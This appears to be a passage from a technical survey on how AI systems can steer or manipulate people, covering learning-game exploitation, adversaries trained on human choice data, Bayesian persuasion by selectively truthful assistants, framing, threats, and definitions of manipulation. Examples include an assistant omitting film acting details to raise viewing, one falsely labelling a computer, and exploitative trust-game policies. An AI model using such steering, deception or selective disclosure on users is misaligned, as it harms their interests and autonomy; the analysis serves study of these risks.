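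Under mild assumptions, the optimiser can get almost as much per round as a Stackelberg leader by repeatedly playing the leader's policy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. The learner will eventually find this response, whichever no-regret algorithm it uses. An AI facing a person who learned this way could therefore get the benefits of commitment without announcing anything. This need not be bad for the person, since both players gained when the assistant in the first section's game committed to *plain*.

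Deng and colleagues also show that the optimiser can sometimes do better than a leader by changing its behaviour partway through. This works against "mean-based" learners, which favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. The table gives their example, listing the optimiser's payoff first and using 0.01 for a small positive number.

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
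|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser: top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play *bottom* while the learner plays *right*. But a learner who expects *bottom* more than half the time will choose *middle*, so a leader can get at most 0.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays *top* for the first 500 and *bottom* for the rest:

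1. In the first half, the learner settles on *left*. By round 500, *left* would have earned 5 in total, *right* 0 and *middle* −500.
2. When the optimiser switches, *left* starts losing 1 per round and falls behind *right* after about five rounds.
3. *Middle* is now the best action, but it needs the whole second half to make up for its poor record. The learner plays *right* almost until the end.

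The optimiser gets 2 per round for nearly all of the second half, or about 1 per round overall. The learner gets about 0. It has no regret in the technical sense, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But it would have gained almost 500 if it had played *middle* in every round where it played *right*. An algorithm that leaves no room for such improvements has "no swap regret", and Deng and colleagues prove that a learner using one limits the optimiser to the leader's payoff. Any no-regret algorithm also sets this limit if the learner has only two actions or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

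A person who avoids an option because it used to be bad, long after it has become the best one, is making the mean-based learner's mistake. It would help them to look back at the occasions when they chose each option and ask how well it worked and what they could have done instead.

According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), the optimiser can still get at least the leader's payoff when the learner has private information. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that this guarantee can fail with two or more learners, whose responses also depend on each other. The optimiser is then guaranteed only a weaker benchmark, which allows for the learners coordinating their responses. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures an optimiser's success by its "Stackelberg regret", or how far it falls short of the leader's payoff.

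### How far the analogy with people holds

The machines in these experiments had several advantages that an AI steering a person might lack. The other player's learning rule was known or could be discovered, and it stayed the same. The machines could also train against it many times, and the other player did not become suspicious. Experiments with people suggest that recorded behaviour can make up for the lack of some of these advantages.

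An AI seldom knows a person's learning rule, but it may be able to steer them without it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had repeatedly chosen between two squares on a screen, each of which might give a reward. They then trained an "adversary" to steer this network towards one of the squares, and tested the adversary on 157 new people. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

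People chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. The adversary mostly gave the target square its rewards when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were likely to miss them. For example, some people went straight back to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary then placed a reward on the other square, where they wouldn't see it.

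The adversary needed an accurate model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It steered the algorithm to the target 73 per cent of the time, but the network that imitated people only 58 per cent. The adversary trained on human data steered the algorithm to the target only 55 per cent of the time. A LOLA agent that assumed people were naive learners might be just as mistaken. The machine in the cursor game needed no such model, but it could run repeated trials with each person.

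Shaping algorithms are harder to train on people because they play through the same learner's history many times, and nobody can reset a person to how they were before they first opened an app. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it infeasible to train their adversary on people directly, so they trained it on simulated participants for hundreds of thousands of steps. A company with millions of users could also learn how to treat new users from the early months of previous users' histories.

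An AI can learn to influence people from recordings in which nobody does so successfully. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 25 recordings of pairs of people playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked. In one new task, the team earned double if the human delivered the soup. The AI learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who would then drop an onion and serve the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose, but the AI combined two things that different players had done. Some had put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

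The ten people who played with this AI scored higher with it than with AIs that imitated human players. Their scores also rose during the game, which suggests they were changing how they played. These results are good evidence that the method can work, but they come from only ten people and a simple game, so they don't establish much about how often it would.

A shaper also relies on the learning rule staying the same or changing in ways the shaper can predict. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push people into situations the original data did not cover, where its model of their behavior is poor.

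Hong and colleagues handle changes in a partner's strategy by having the AI keep estimating it. In another task, soups made only from tomatoes earned double, so the AI blocked its partner's path to the onions. Once the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, the AI went back to its own work. To check that the AI's success came from influencing people, the researchers also paired it with a program that always fetched onions. With that partner, it did no better than the other AIs in the study.

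An adversary can sometimes steer people without adapting to each one. In a third kind of task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary chose the order of the shapes without seeing anyone's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary did this partly by putting more of the rare shapes near the end, when people had become more likely to press the key by mistake. Exploiting a weakness that most people share may therefore be enough to produce a modest effect.

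Suspicion is the condition these experiments tested least. In the task with the squares, people saw only the result of the square they chose, so they had little chance of noticing the pattern. The trust game gave people more evidence of a pattern. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its earnings as the trustee, who decides how much of the tripled investment to return. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, much as the far-sighted video service reduced $x$ towards the end. The adversary earned significantly more from the 209 people who played with it than a trustee that made random repayments did.

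Those investors could see the repayments shrinking, but only when the game was nearly over. In a longer relationship, a person would have time to withdraw. The same researchers trained another trustee to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also repaid generously early on to encourage investment, but then used the larger investments to even out the earnings. Someone who distrusted all early generosity would therefore avoid fair partners as well as exploitative ones.

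The algorithms also have trouble with players who are not naive. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant", because they expect to shape the other player without having to adapt in turn. Lu and colleagues point out that even an extortioner is vulnerable to a learner who realises the extortioner can change too, and who punishes it until it does.

A user could defeat the video service by no longer adapting to its recommendations, much as holding still would have defeated the machine in the cursor game. $\eta$ would fall to zero and the shaping term would disappear, so a service that detected the change would return to $x = 0$. A service that didn't detect it would keep making sensational recommendations, which would lower its payoff without affecting the user's habit. But users can only decide to stop adapting if they know their habit is changing, and they can't tell this from their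 own payoff once the habit has caught up.

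## Bayesian persuasion: influence through choosing what to reveal

An AI can change what a person does without lying or exploiting mistakes in how the person learns. In a persuasion game, one player, the sender, decides what information another, the receiver, will have when choosing an action. The receiver knows how and why the sender selects this information, and draws the correct conclusions from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the standard model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) and showed that the sender can often still gain a great deal.

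### A prosecutor and a judge

The game has four steps:

1. Both players start with the same prior $\mu_0$, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world $\omega$.
2. The sender commits to a signalling scheme $\pi(s \mid \omega)$, which gives the probability of each signal $s$ in each state.
3. The scheme produces a signal, which the sender cannot alter or withhold.
4. The receiver, who knows $\pi$, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If two actions tie, the receiver takes the one the sender prefers.

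In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result.

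With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result has probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$, and the probability of guilt after such a result is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent.

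The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. Their verdict is correct for the 30 per cent who are guilty and for the 40 per cent whom the investigation clears, so they are right 70 per cent of the time, just as they would have been by acquitting everyone. The investigation changes most of the verdicts without changing how often the judge is right.

### Why beliefs must average out

The sender cannot move the receiver's beliefs in one direction on average. Let $P(s)$ be the overall probability of signal $s$, and $\mu_s(\omega)$ the receiver's belief after seeing it. By Bayes' rule, $P(s)\,\mu_s(\omega) = \pi(s \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)$. Adding this up over all signals gives

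$$\sum_s P(s)\, \mu_s(\omega) = \mu_0(\omega) \sum_s \pi(s \mid \omega) = \mu_0(\omega),$$

because the probabilities of the signals in any state sum to one. For the judge, $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. For any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, some scheme produces it.

The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Raising that belief from 0.3 to 0.5 wins a conviction, and lowering it to 0 does the prosecutor no harm, since the judge would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway.

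We can read the best scheme off a graph. Let $\hat{v}(\mu)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$. For the prosecutor, it is 0 when $\mu < 0.5$ and 1 when $\mu \geq 0.5$. A scheme that splits the prior into two beliefs gives the sender a payoff on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph. The sender's highest possible payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below $\hat{v}$. Drawing this curve is called concavification. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at $\mu = 0$ to 1 at $\mu = 0.5$, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. More generally, if the receiver acts only when their belief reaches a threshold $t$, and the prior $\mu_0$ is below $t$, the sender can obtain the action with probability $\mu_0/t$.

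If $\hat{v}$ is already concave, the sender does best to reveal nothing. If it is convex, the sender does best to reveal everything.

### An assistant that tells only the truth

The streaming assistant in the section on influence diagrams faced almost the same problem as the prosecutor. Its objective was for the user to watch everything, but the user would watch only films that were at least 50 per cent likely to suit them. The user ignored the assistant because it could not commit to a policy.

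Now suppose the assistant can commit to a rule for what it reveals. Of every 100 films, 30 suit the user, 40 are badly written, and 30 are well written but badly acted. The assistant always says truthfully whether a film is well written and never mentions the acting.

| What the assistant describes | Films watched | Films the user is right to watch or skip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| The writing | 60 | 70 |
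| The writing and the acting | 30 | 100 |

The assistant's statements are accurate, and the user knows what it leaves out. The user's remaining defence is to ask about the acting or read a review, but the basic model rules this out because the sender controls all the information the receiver gets. The next section discusses whether this selective disclosure counts as manipulation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would give the sender a higher payoff with the same receiver. An auditor can use this maximum as a check. If users watched 80 of every 100 films, they could not all be well-informed Bayesians with the payoffs above. Some would have to be wrong about the films or the assistant's rule, or have tastes that had changed.

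### How much a user can gain from a misaligned assistant

The user in this example gains nothing from the assistant's advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, examine how far this improves when one message covers many questions. Their user answers $n$ yes-or-no questions and gets a point for each correct answer. The AI knows all the answers and gets a point whenever the user says yes. If the user would score $R_0$ on average without help, then under any scheme that is best for the AI they score at most

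$$\frac{n + R_0}{2}.$$

For example, someone who would get 6 out of 10 right without the AI can expect at most 8 with its help. Anyone can get at least half right on average using only the prior, so the AI never raises the user's score by more than 50 per cent.

The proof starts from a limit on the total points. If the true answer to a question is yes, the user and the AI can each get a point, but if it is no, only one of them can. Once the AI has more than a certain number of points, each further point is one the user can't get.

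The AI can also guarantee itself a good score by showing the user two complete answer sheets, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the prior, without saying which is which. Wherever either sheet has a yes, yes is at least 50 per cent likely to be correct, so the user says yes. The AI's best scheme must earn at least as much, which limits the points left for the user.

If the answers are independent, the AI can treat each question as a separate trial and leave the user no better off on any of them. Correlated answers help the user, because evidence about one question also reveals something about the others. In an example with six questions, the user's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, about 26 per cent. Yachbes and Tardos leave open whether any case comes closer to 50 per cent.

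### When the sender cannot commit

Economists call communication cheap talk when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. A prosecutor who could say anything would call every defendant guilty. The judge would then ignore the prosecutor, whose expected payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender can persuade a rational receiver because it cannot say whatever it likes.

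The sender does not need full commitment, however. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same even if the sender can conceal results, provided that the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. A judge who knows about a forensic test will treat the prosecutor's silence about the result as a sign that it went badly for the prosecution.

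AI models seem to fit the commitment assumption fairly well, since they are expensive to train and companies deploy them with fixed weights. But companies can also change a model's instructions overnight. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a sender with partial commitment. With some probability, the receiver gets a report that follows the announced rule. Otherwise, the sender can choose any message, and the receiver cannot tell which has happened.

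Suppose the film assistant follows its rule with probability $\chi$ for each film and otherwise recommends the film regardless. If the rule recommends unsuitable films with probability $q$, the assistant recommends them with probability $\chi q + (1-\chi)$ overall. The user follows the recommendations as long as this probability is at most 3/7. When $\chi$ is at least 4/7, the assistant can offset the extra recommendations with a stricter rule and still get 60 views per 100 films. When $\chi$ is below 4/7, the probability stays above 3/7 even if the rule never recommends an unsuitable film, so the user skips everything. With a suitably strict rule, a company can therefore break its promise two times in five without losing any views, but it loses its whole audience if it does so half the time.

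### When the user has to work out the rule

Few people know how an assistant selects what to tell them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users observe a model's selection rule indirectly, by knowing which product they are using and how it has responded to them and others in the past.

A user who sees only the films the assistant recommends can take a long time to learn whether it is following the best scheme. Suppose the user initially thinks it equally likely that the assistant follows that scheme, so that half of the recommended films suit them, or that it recommends everything, so that only 30 per cent do. If it does recommend everything, the user must watch about 36 films on average before the evidence favours that explanation by 20 to 1. The user must also be able to tell whether each film suited them, and a new version of the assistant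 would make some of the old evidence irrelevant.

### Different starting beliefs

Suppose the user does know the rule but is wrong about the films. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. In the film example, 30 per cent of films really suit the user. The assistant recommends all of those, and as many of the others as it can without losing the user's attention:

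| Share of films the user thinks suit them | Films watched per 100 | Films the user is right to watch or skip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 83 |
| 30% | 60 | 70 |
| 40% | 77 | 53 |

Without an assistant, all three users would skip every film and be right about 70 of them. The optimist does worse than that with the assistant. This could never happen to a Bayesian with accurate beliefs, who would ignore any advice they expected to leave them worse off. The pessimist does better, because the assistant has to be more informative to persuade them.

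An assistant would therefore benefit from having optimistic users, and it may be able to make them more optimistic. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the model. A framing is a message that stays the same whatever the facts are, but shifts the receiver's prior. For instance, a clothing brand might choose one slogan for a whole range, then use different discounts to signal the quality of each product.

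Their version of the courtroom example shows how little framing may be needed to change the judge's decisions. The scheme recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. If the judge's prior is 0.33, a recommendation to convict leaves guilt just under 50 per cent likely, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the prior to one third, the judge follows every recommendation, and the probability of a conviction rises from 0 to about 0.66. A survey of the judge's beliefs would probably miss such a small change in the prior.

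This sensitivity is also a risk for the sender, who loses everything if the framing works slightly less well than expected. Dütting and colleagues prove that the sudden jump disappears if the sender can choose the framing and the scheme together. They use language models to estimate how people would react to a slogan and to search for better slogans.

### When the sender misjudges what the receiver wants

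The sender also has to know the receiver's threshold. If the assistant designs its scheme for a user who needs films to be 50 per cent likely to suit them, but the user actually requires 60 per cent, the user skips every film. If it assumes 60 per cent when the user requires only 50, it loses just ten of the 60 views it could have had. Robertson finds a similar asymmetry for judges who are especially averse to convicting the innocent. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even if this aversion is extreme, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate it.

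The threshold also gives users some power. A user who could commit to watching only films that were at least 90 per cent likely to suit them would make the assistant reveal almost everything. It would recommend about 33 films per 100, of which 30 would suit the user. This commitment is hard to keep, because if the assistant offered a film with a 60 per cent chance of suiting them, they would prefer to watch it.

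### Competition between misaligned assistants

A user might also get better information by consulting several assistants with different biases. Collina and colleagues study when this works. Their providers each commit to a rule for conducting conversations, and the user then decides how to question the assistants and what to do. If $U_i(a,y)$ is provider $i$'s payoff when the user takes action $a$ in state $y$, and $u(a,y)$ is the user's payoff, the main condition is that

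$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, and $c$ is a constant. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes within $\varepsilon$ of the user's, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. No single provider has to be close to the user.

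A doctor might consult assistants sponsored by different drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. If the doctor must prescribe one of these drugs and the companies' biases are equally strong, the biases cancel in the average, and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

Suppose the companies are in a Nash equilibrium, and any one of them could tell the doctor enough to make the best choice. Since none of them would gain by doing so, each company's payoff is at least as high as it would be if the doctor had full information. The same is then true of the average of their payoffs. This average equals the doctor's payoff, so the doctor already does as well as with full information. If $\varepsilon$ is not zero, the doctor loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by the same argument.

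Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who tests all the assistants and then relies on the best one. They compare the user's payoff with what a perfectly aligned assistant could have achieved, and they do not assume that any assistant could lead the user to the ideal choice.

The condition is more demanding if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and each company gains 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug. With two companies, the average contains a bias of 0.15 towards prescribing something, and the doctor can lose up to 0.15 under the theorem. With ten companies, both figures fall to 0.03. But if every company gained 0.3 from any prescription, adding competitors would not reduce the shared bias. Assistants that all earn money from the time people spend with them might be in this position, since none of them would gain from telling people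 to log off.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of misaligned assistants' preferences can approximate a user's. A language model rated 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which represented the user, and under 100 reworded prompts, which represented the assistants. The best weighted average of the assistants' ratings matched the user's with about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single assistant. For film ratings by real viewers, the reduction was more than 70 per cent. Weighted averages of nine language models' answers to opinion surveys also matched individual Americans better than any one model did.

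Rewording a prompt mostly scatters errors around the right target, which makes the condition easier to meet, although assistants with quite different personas gave similar results. None of these tests involved strategic behaviour. In separate simulations of small games with up to six assistants, the user always did at least as well in equilibrium as the theorem predicts, and adding a second assistant usually improved the user's outcome substantially.

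*Emergent Alignment via Competition* treats all users as one person. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users with different preferences. The outcome depends on whether a provider can offer each user a different model. If it can, and if its interests divide into separate parts for each user, competition works for each user separately, and every user does nearly as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knows what all the providers know.

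If everyone gets the same model, competition can fail under the same conditions. A provider may withhold information from all its users because a few would use it in ways the provider dislikes, and some equilibria give users essentially nothing useful. Collina and colleagues rule this out with additional assumptions, mainly that each provider's payoff is a weighted combination of users' payoffs. In survey data, this assumption fitted worse than the condition for personalised models, with errors about 40 per cent larger.

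These results count in favour of personalised assistants, but only for users whose preferences stay the same. The memory that lets an assistant tailor information to a user could also help it learn how to change what that user wants.

### Persuasion by language models

Researchers have used the theory to measure how well language models persuade and to train them to persuade better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for 475 claims taken from collections of human debates. The receiver was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

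The most persuasive model, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Training by trial and error raised a much smaller model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also became more persuasive with two receivers it had not trained with, so the improvement was not specific to one receiver. All the models tested are now well behind the best ones.

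The experiment is weaker evidence about people, because its 45 human participants read transcripts and judged whether the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade them. The results also varied greatly by receiver. DeepSeek-R1's single message moved another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama.

The averaging rule implies that even a skilled sender cannot change the average position of a receiver that has accurate prior beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and moves along the scale in proportion to them. A rational receiver can show an average gain only if its position changes in jumps, as the judge's verdict does, or if its prior was wrong. Otherwise, the gain measures how far the receiver departs from Bayesian reasoning.

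In an ordinary conversation, the receiver does not know the sender's rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the persuader announce one. A car seller, for example, might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 per cent chance that they are lying about it. The seller then describes the car and explains what the buyer should conclude.

In tests on other language models, DeepSeek-V3.1 won acceptance in 98 per cent of cases when it knew the relevant probabilities and payoffs and set out the calculation, compared with 58 per cent for simple persuasion and 56 per cent for classical rhetoric. When neither side was given the numbers, a version of the method in everyday language won acceptance in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for simple persuasion and 86 per cent for classical rhetoric. A very small model did no better with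 the calculations than without them at first, but it reached 95 per cent after He and colleagues trained it on about 1,700 successful examples.

But a seller can announce a rule without being committed to it. Suppose 45 per cent of the seller's cars are good, and the seller claims to praise every good car and 80 per cent of the bad ones. If the buyer believes this, hearing a car praised raises their probability that it is good to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.8) = 0.506$, which may be enough to make them buy. A seller who praises every car could make the same announcement, and the real probability would still be 0.45. Admitting to some dishonesty may therefore make a persuader seem more trustworthy without making it so. The announced odds are cheap talk unless something outside the conversation, such as a record of past sales, supports them.

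### Beliefs can change, but tastes cannot

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender cannot affect the receiver's payoffs, so the preference parameter $\theta$ stays fixed. The model can include people who learn about their own tastes, because the unknown state may be whether they would enjoy something, but not an assistant that makes them enjoy it.

A small change to the film example shows what this leaves out. Suppose that months of recommendations have made the user mind wasted evenings less. An unsuitable film used to be worth $-1$ to them and is now worth $-2/3$, while a suitable one is still worth 1. Their threshold falls from 50 to 40 per cent, so the assistant can now get them to watch $0.3/0.4$, or 75 per cent, of all films. Of every 100 films, they watch 30 that suit them and 45 that do not. They break even by their new standards, as they did before, but lose 15 by their original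 ones. Whether they are worse off therefore depends on which $\theta$ is used to evaluate the outcome, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

The averaging rule does not protect users from an assistant that changes their preferences. If an assistant makes Bayesian users more confident about some films, it must make them less confident about others, but it could shift every user's tastes in the same direction. An auditor can also check beliefs about films against the share that turn out to suit people, but has no similar way to check how much someone should mind a wasted evening.

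## Whether a fully rational human can be manipulated

A fully rational human has fixed preferences, a correct model of the game and of the AI's policy, beliefs that follow Bayes' rule exactly, and always makes the best choice available. A short argument seems to show that an AI cannot manipulate such a person by telling them things:

1. The person's preferences stay the same whatever the AI says.
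2. The person knows the AI's policy, so they know how likely each message is in each situation. Bayes' rule then gives them calibrated beliefs, which means that things they consider 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time.
3. A message changes only what the person knows. They can still do whatever they would have done without it, with the same results.
4. Therefore, no policy for sending messages can leave the person worse off on average, by their own standards, than silence would.
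5. Manipulating someone means leaving them worse off by their own standards, so no such policy is manipulative.

The claim that messages cannot hurt on average is a standard theorem of decision theory, which says that the value of information is never negative. If $u(a,\omega)$ is the person's payoff from action $a$ in state $\omega$, and message $s$ has probability $P(s)$, then

$$\sum_s P(s) \max_a E[u(a,\omega) \mid s] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\, E[u(a,\omega) \mid s] = \max_a E[u(a,\omega)].$$

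On the left, the person picks the best action for each message, while on the right they pick one action and stick to it whatever they hear. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who can respond to messages can also ignore them.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example. An assistant tries to install a program that a user needs for an experiment, and succeeds half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the program is installed and −2 if not. Without a report from the assistant, the user should not run it, because the average payoff would be −0.5. With an accurate report, the user runs it only when it will work and gets 0.5 on average.

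The theorem applies only to the user's average payoff, though. Suppose the assistant also reports success after 30 per cent of its failures. A user who knows this should still trust the reports, which are worth 0.2 to them on average. But 15 per cent of the time they now run an experiment that is bound to fail, and they would have avoided all of these losses if the assistant had said nothing.

### Assistants that hide things for the user's benefit

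Emmons and colleagues ask whether an AI that wants exactly what the human wants would ever hide information. Their model, the partially observable assistance game, builds on the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In both games, the players share a payoff that depends on a fixed $\theta$, which only the human observes, but in the partially observable game neither player sees the whole state of the world. Each player gets their own observations, whose probabilities depend on both players' actions, so the AI can affect what the human sees.

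Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can work out the correct probability of every state from what they have seen. The proof treats the assistant as part of the human's environment, whereas the usual simplification treats the human as part of the assistant's. The result still holds if the policy changes according to a rule the human knows, or if the human is unsure of the policy but starts with calibrated beliefs about it. An assistant that hides things makes such a human less certain but not miscalibrated, so Emmons and colleagues write about "interference" rather than deception.

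An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information. A perfectly aligned assistant sometimes has to interfere. Suppose a user asks which versions of a program are available. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. If six versions are available and two are compatible, the user will pick a compatible one a third of the time from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the four incompatible ones.

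Each removal destroys information when considered alone, but someone who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the two players can always do as well as possible without interference, provided that interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy and not by its separate actions. This extends the value-of-information theorem to cooperative games. The assistant also doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell the user what it knows, without penalty and in terms the user understands.

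An assistant can also have an incentive to interfere when it doesn't know the user's preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The user cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about the brand, but the assistant doesn't know which type the user prefers. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for the user, so it falsely labels one of the two as a graphics machine and watches which one the user picks. If the wrong brand is a loss of 1 for the user and the wrong type is a loss of 10, the false label causes an average loss of 0.5, because the user ends up with a random brand, but it prevents an average loss of 5 later.

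Many people would call this manipulation even though the user benefits, so manipulation may not have to leave people worse off. The trick is necessary only because the user picks whatever looks best at the time. A user who played optimally could use the choice between two similar computers as a code for the preference that matters, and one who could talk to the assistant would say what they wanted.

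### Ways around the theorem

In games with conflicting interests, information can hurt even fully rational players, because other people react to it. Suppose someone has a 10 per cent chance of needing a treatment that costs $50,000, and gladly pays $6,000 for insurance. The insurer makes $1,000 on average. If an AI perfectly predicts who will fall ill and announces this before anyone buys insurance, the market disappears, because healthy people don't need cover and insurers would charge the others the full $50,000. Both sides were better off before the announcement, and neither can undo the damage by ignoring the announcement.

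Threats also work on rational people. Suppose cancelling a companion app would make a user better off by 2. The company announces that it will delete the user's favourite character if they cancel, a loss of 3 to the user. Keeping the character would cost the company nothing. The user stays and misses out on the gain of 2. They believe nothing false, and they give in because they understand the company's policy. Nagging works without a threat, because the unpleasant messages continue until the user gives in. Both tactics change what the user's options are worth as well as what the user knows.

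Selective truth-telling satisfies every assumption of the theorem, so it can't leave a rational user worse off than silence would. But silence may be the wrong baseline. The film assistant that described only the writing left its user no better off than silence would have, although it could have helped the user choose correctly every time. If users have stopped reading reviews because they have an assistant, it is fairer to compare the assistant with the reviews.

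The theorem also assumes that the same preferences govern both the choice and its evaluation, so it doesn't apply when an app changes $\theta$, however accurate the user's beliefs are.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions of manipulation under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. A fully rational human is immune to only some of these.

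| Account | Typical example | Can it happen to a fully rational human? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Subliminal advertising | No, because they know the AI's policy and reason about everything they see |
| Trickery | Iago making Othello jealous | Only as false beliefs in individual cases, since the model has no emotions |
| Pressure | A doctor who will be upset if the patient refuses a drug | Yes, as a cost attached to one of the options |

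None of these ideas fits every case. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Defining it as any influence that isn't rational would include dressing up for a job interview. Trickery includes lying, inducing misplaced guilt and drawing attention to something irrelevant, but not peer pressure. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain what the two have in common.

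Selective truth-telling fits other definitions of manipulation well. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators use our ability to reason to stop us from responding properly to the reasons we have. The film assistant arguably does this. It relies on the user to draw the right conclusion from what it says about the writing, and leaves out the acting so that they will watch more bad films. On this view, a fully rational human can be manipulated because they are rational.

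Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of a meal they have ordered. The rational model can represent this message in several ways. The message may contain information about the meal, in which case the user cannot lose on average. The shame may be a penalty that the user acts to avoid, which makes the message a form of pressure. Or the message may make the user care more about their diet, which changes $\theta$. The user could behave the same way in each case, but the theorem covers only the first.

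*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes AI manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A game with a fully rational human can represent the AI's incentives and the harm to the human, but it rules out covertness by assuming that the human knows the AI's policy. That assumption is probably the least realistic one in the argument.

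### Reasoning correctly from a wrong model of the AI

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. The user mentions a hypothesis $h^*$, picked with a probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot then makes up an example $d$ of the kind one would expect if $h^*$ were true. Averaged over everything that could happen, the user's new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is

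$$\sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')} \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) = p(h).$$

The two sums over hypotheses cancel, so the average belief never moves towards the truth. Yet each user becomes more and more certain of one hypothesis. If a thousand people start out 30 per cent confident in the same false theory, about 300 of them will end up sure of it. The examples also occur exactly as often as the user expected, so the user won't notice anything odd without checking whether the examples depend on what the user said.

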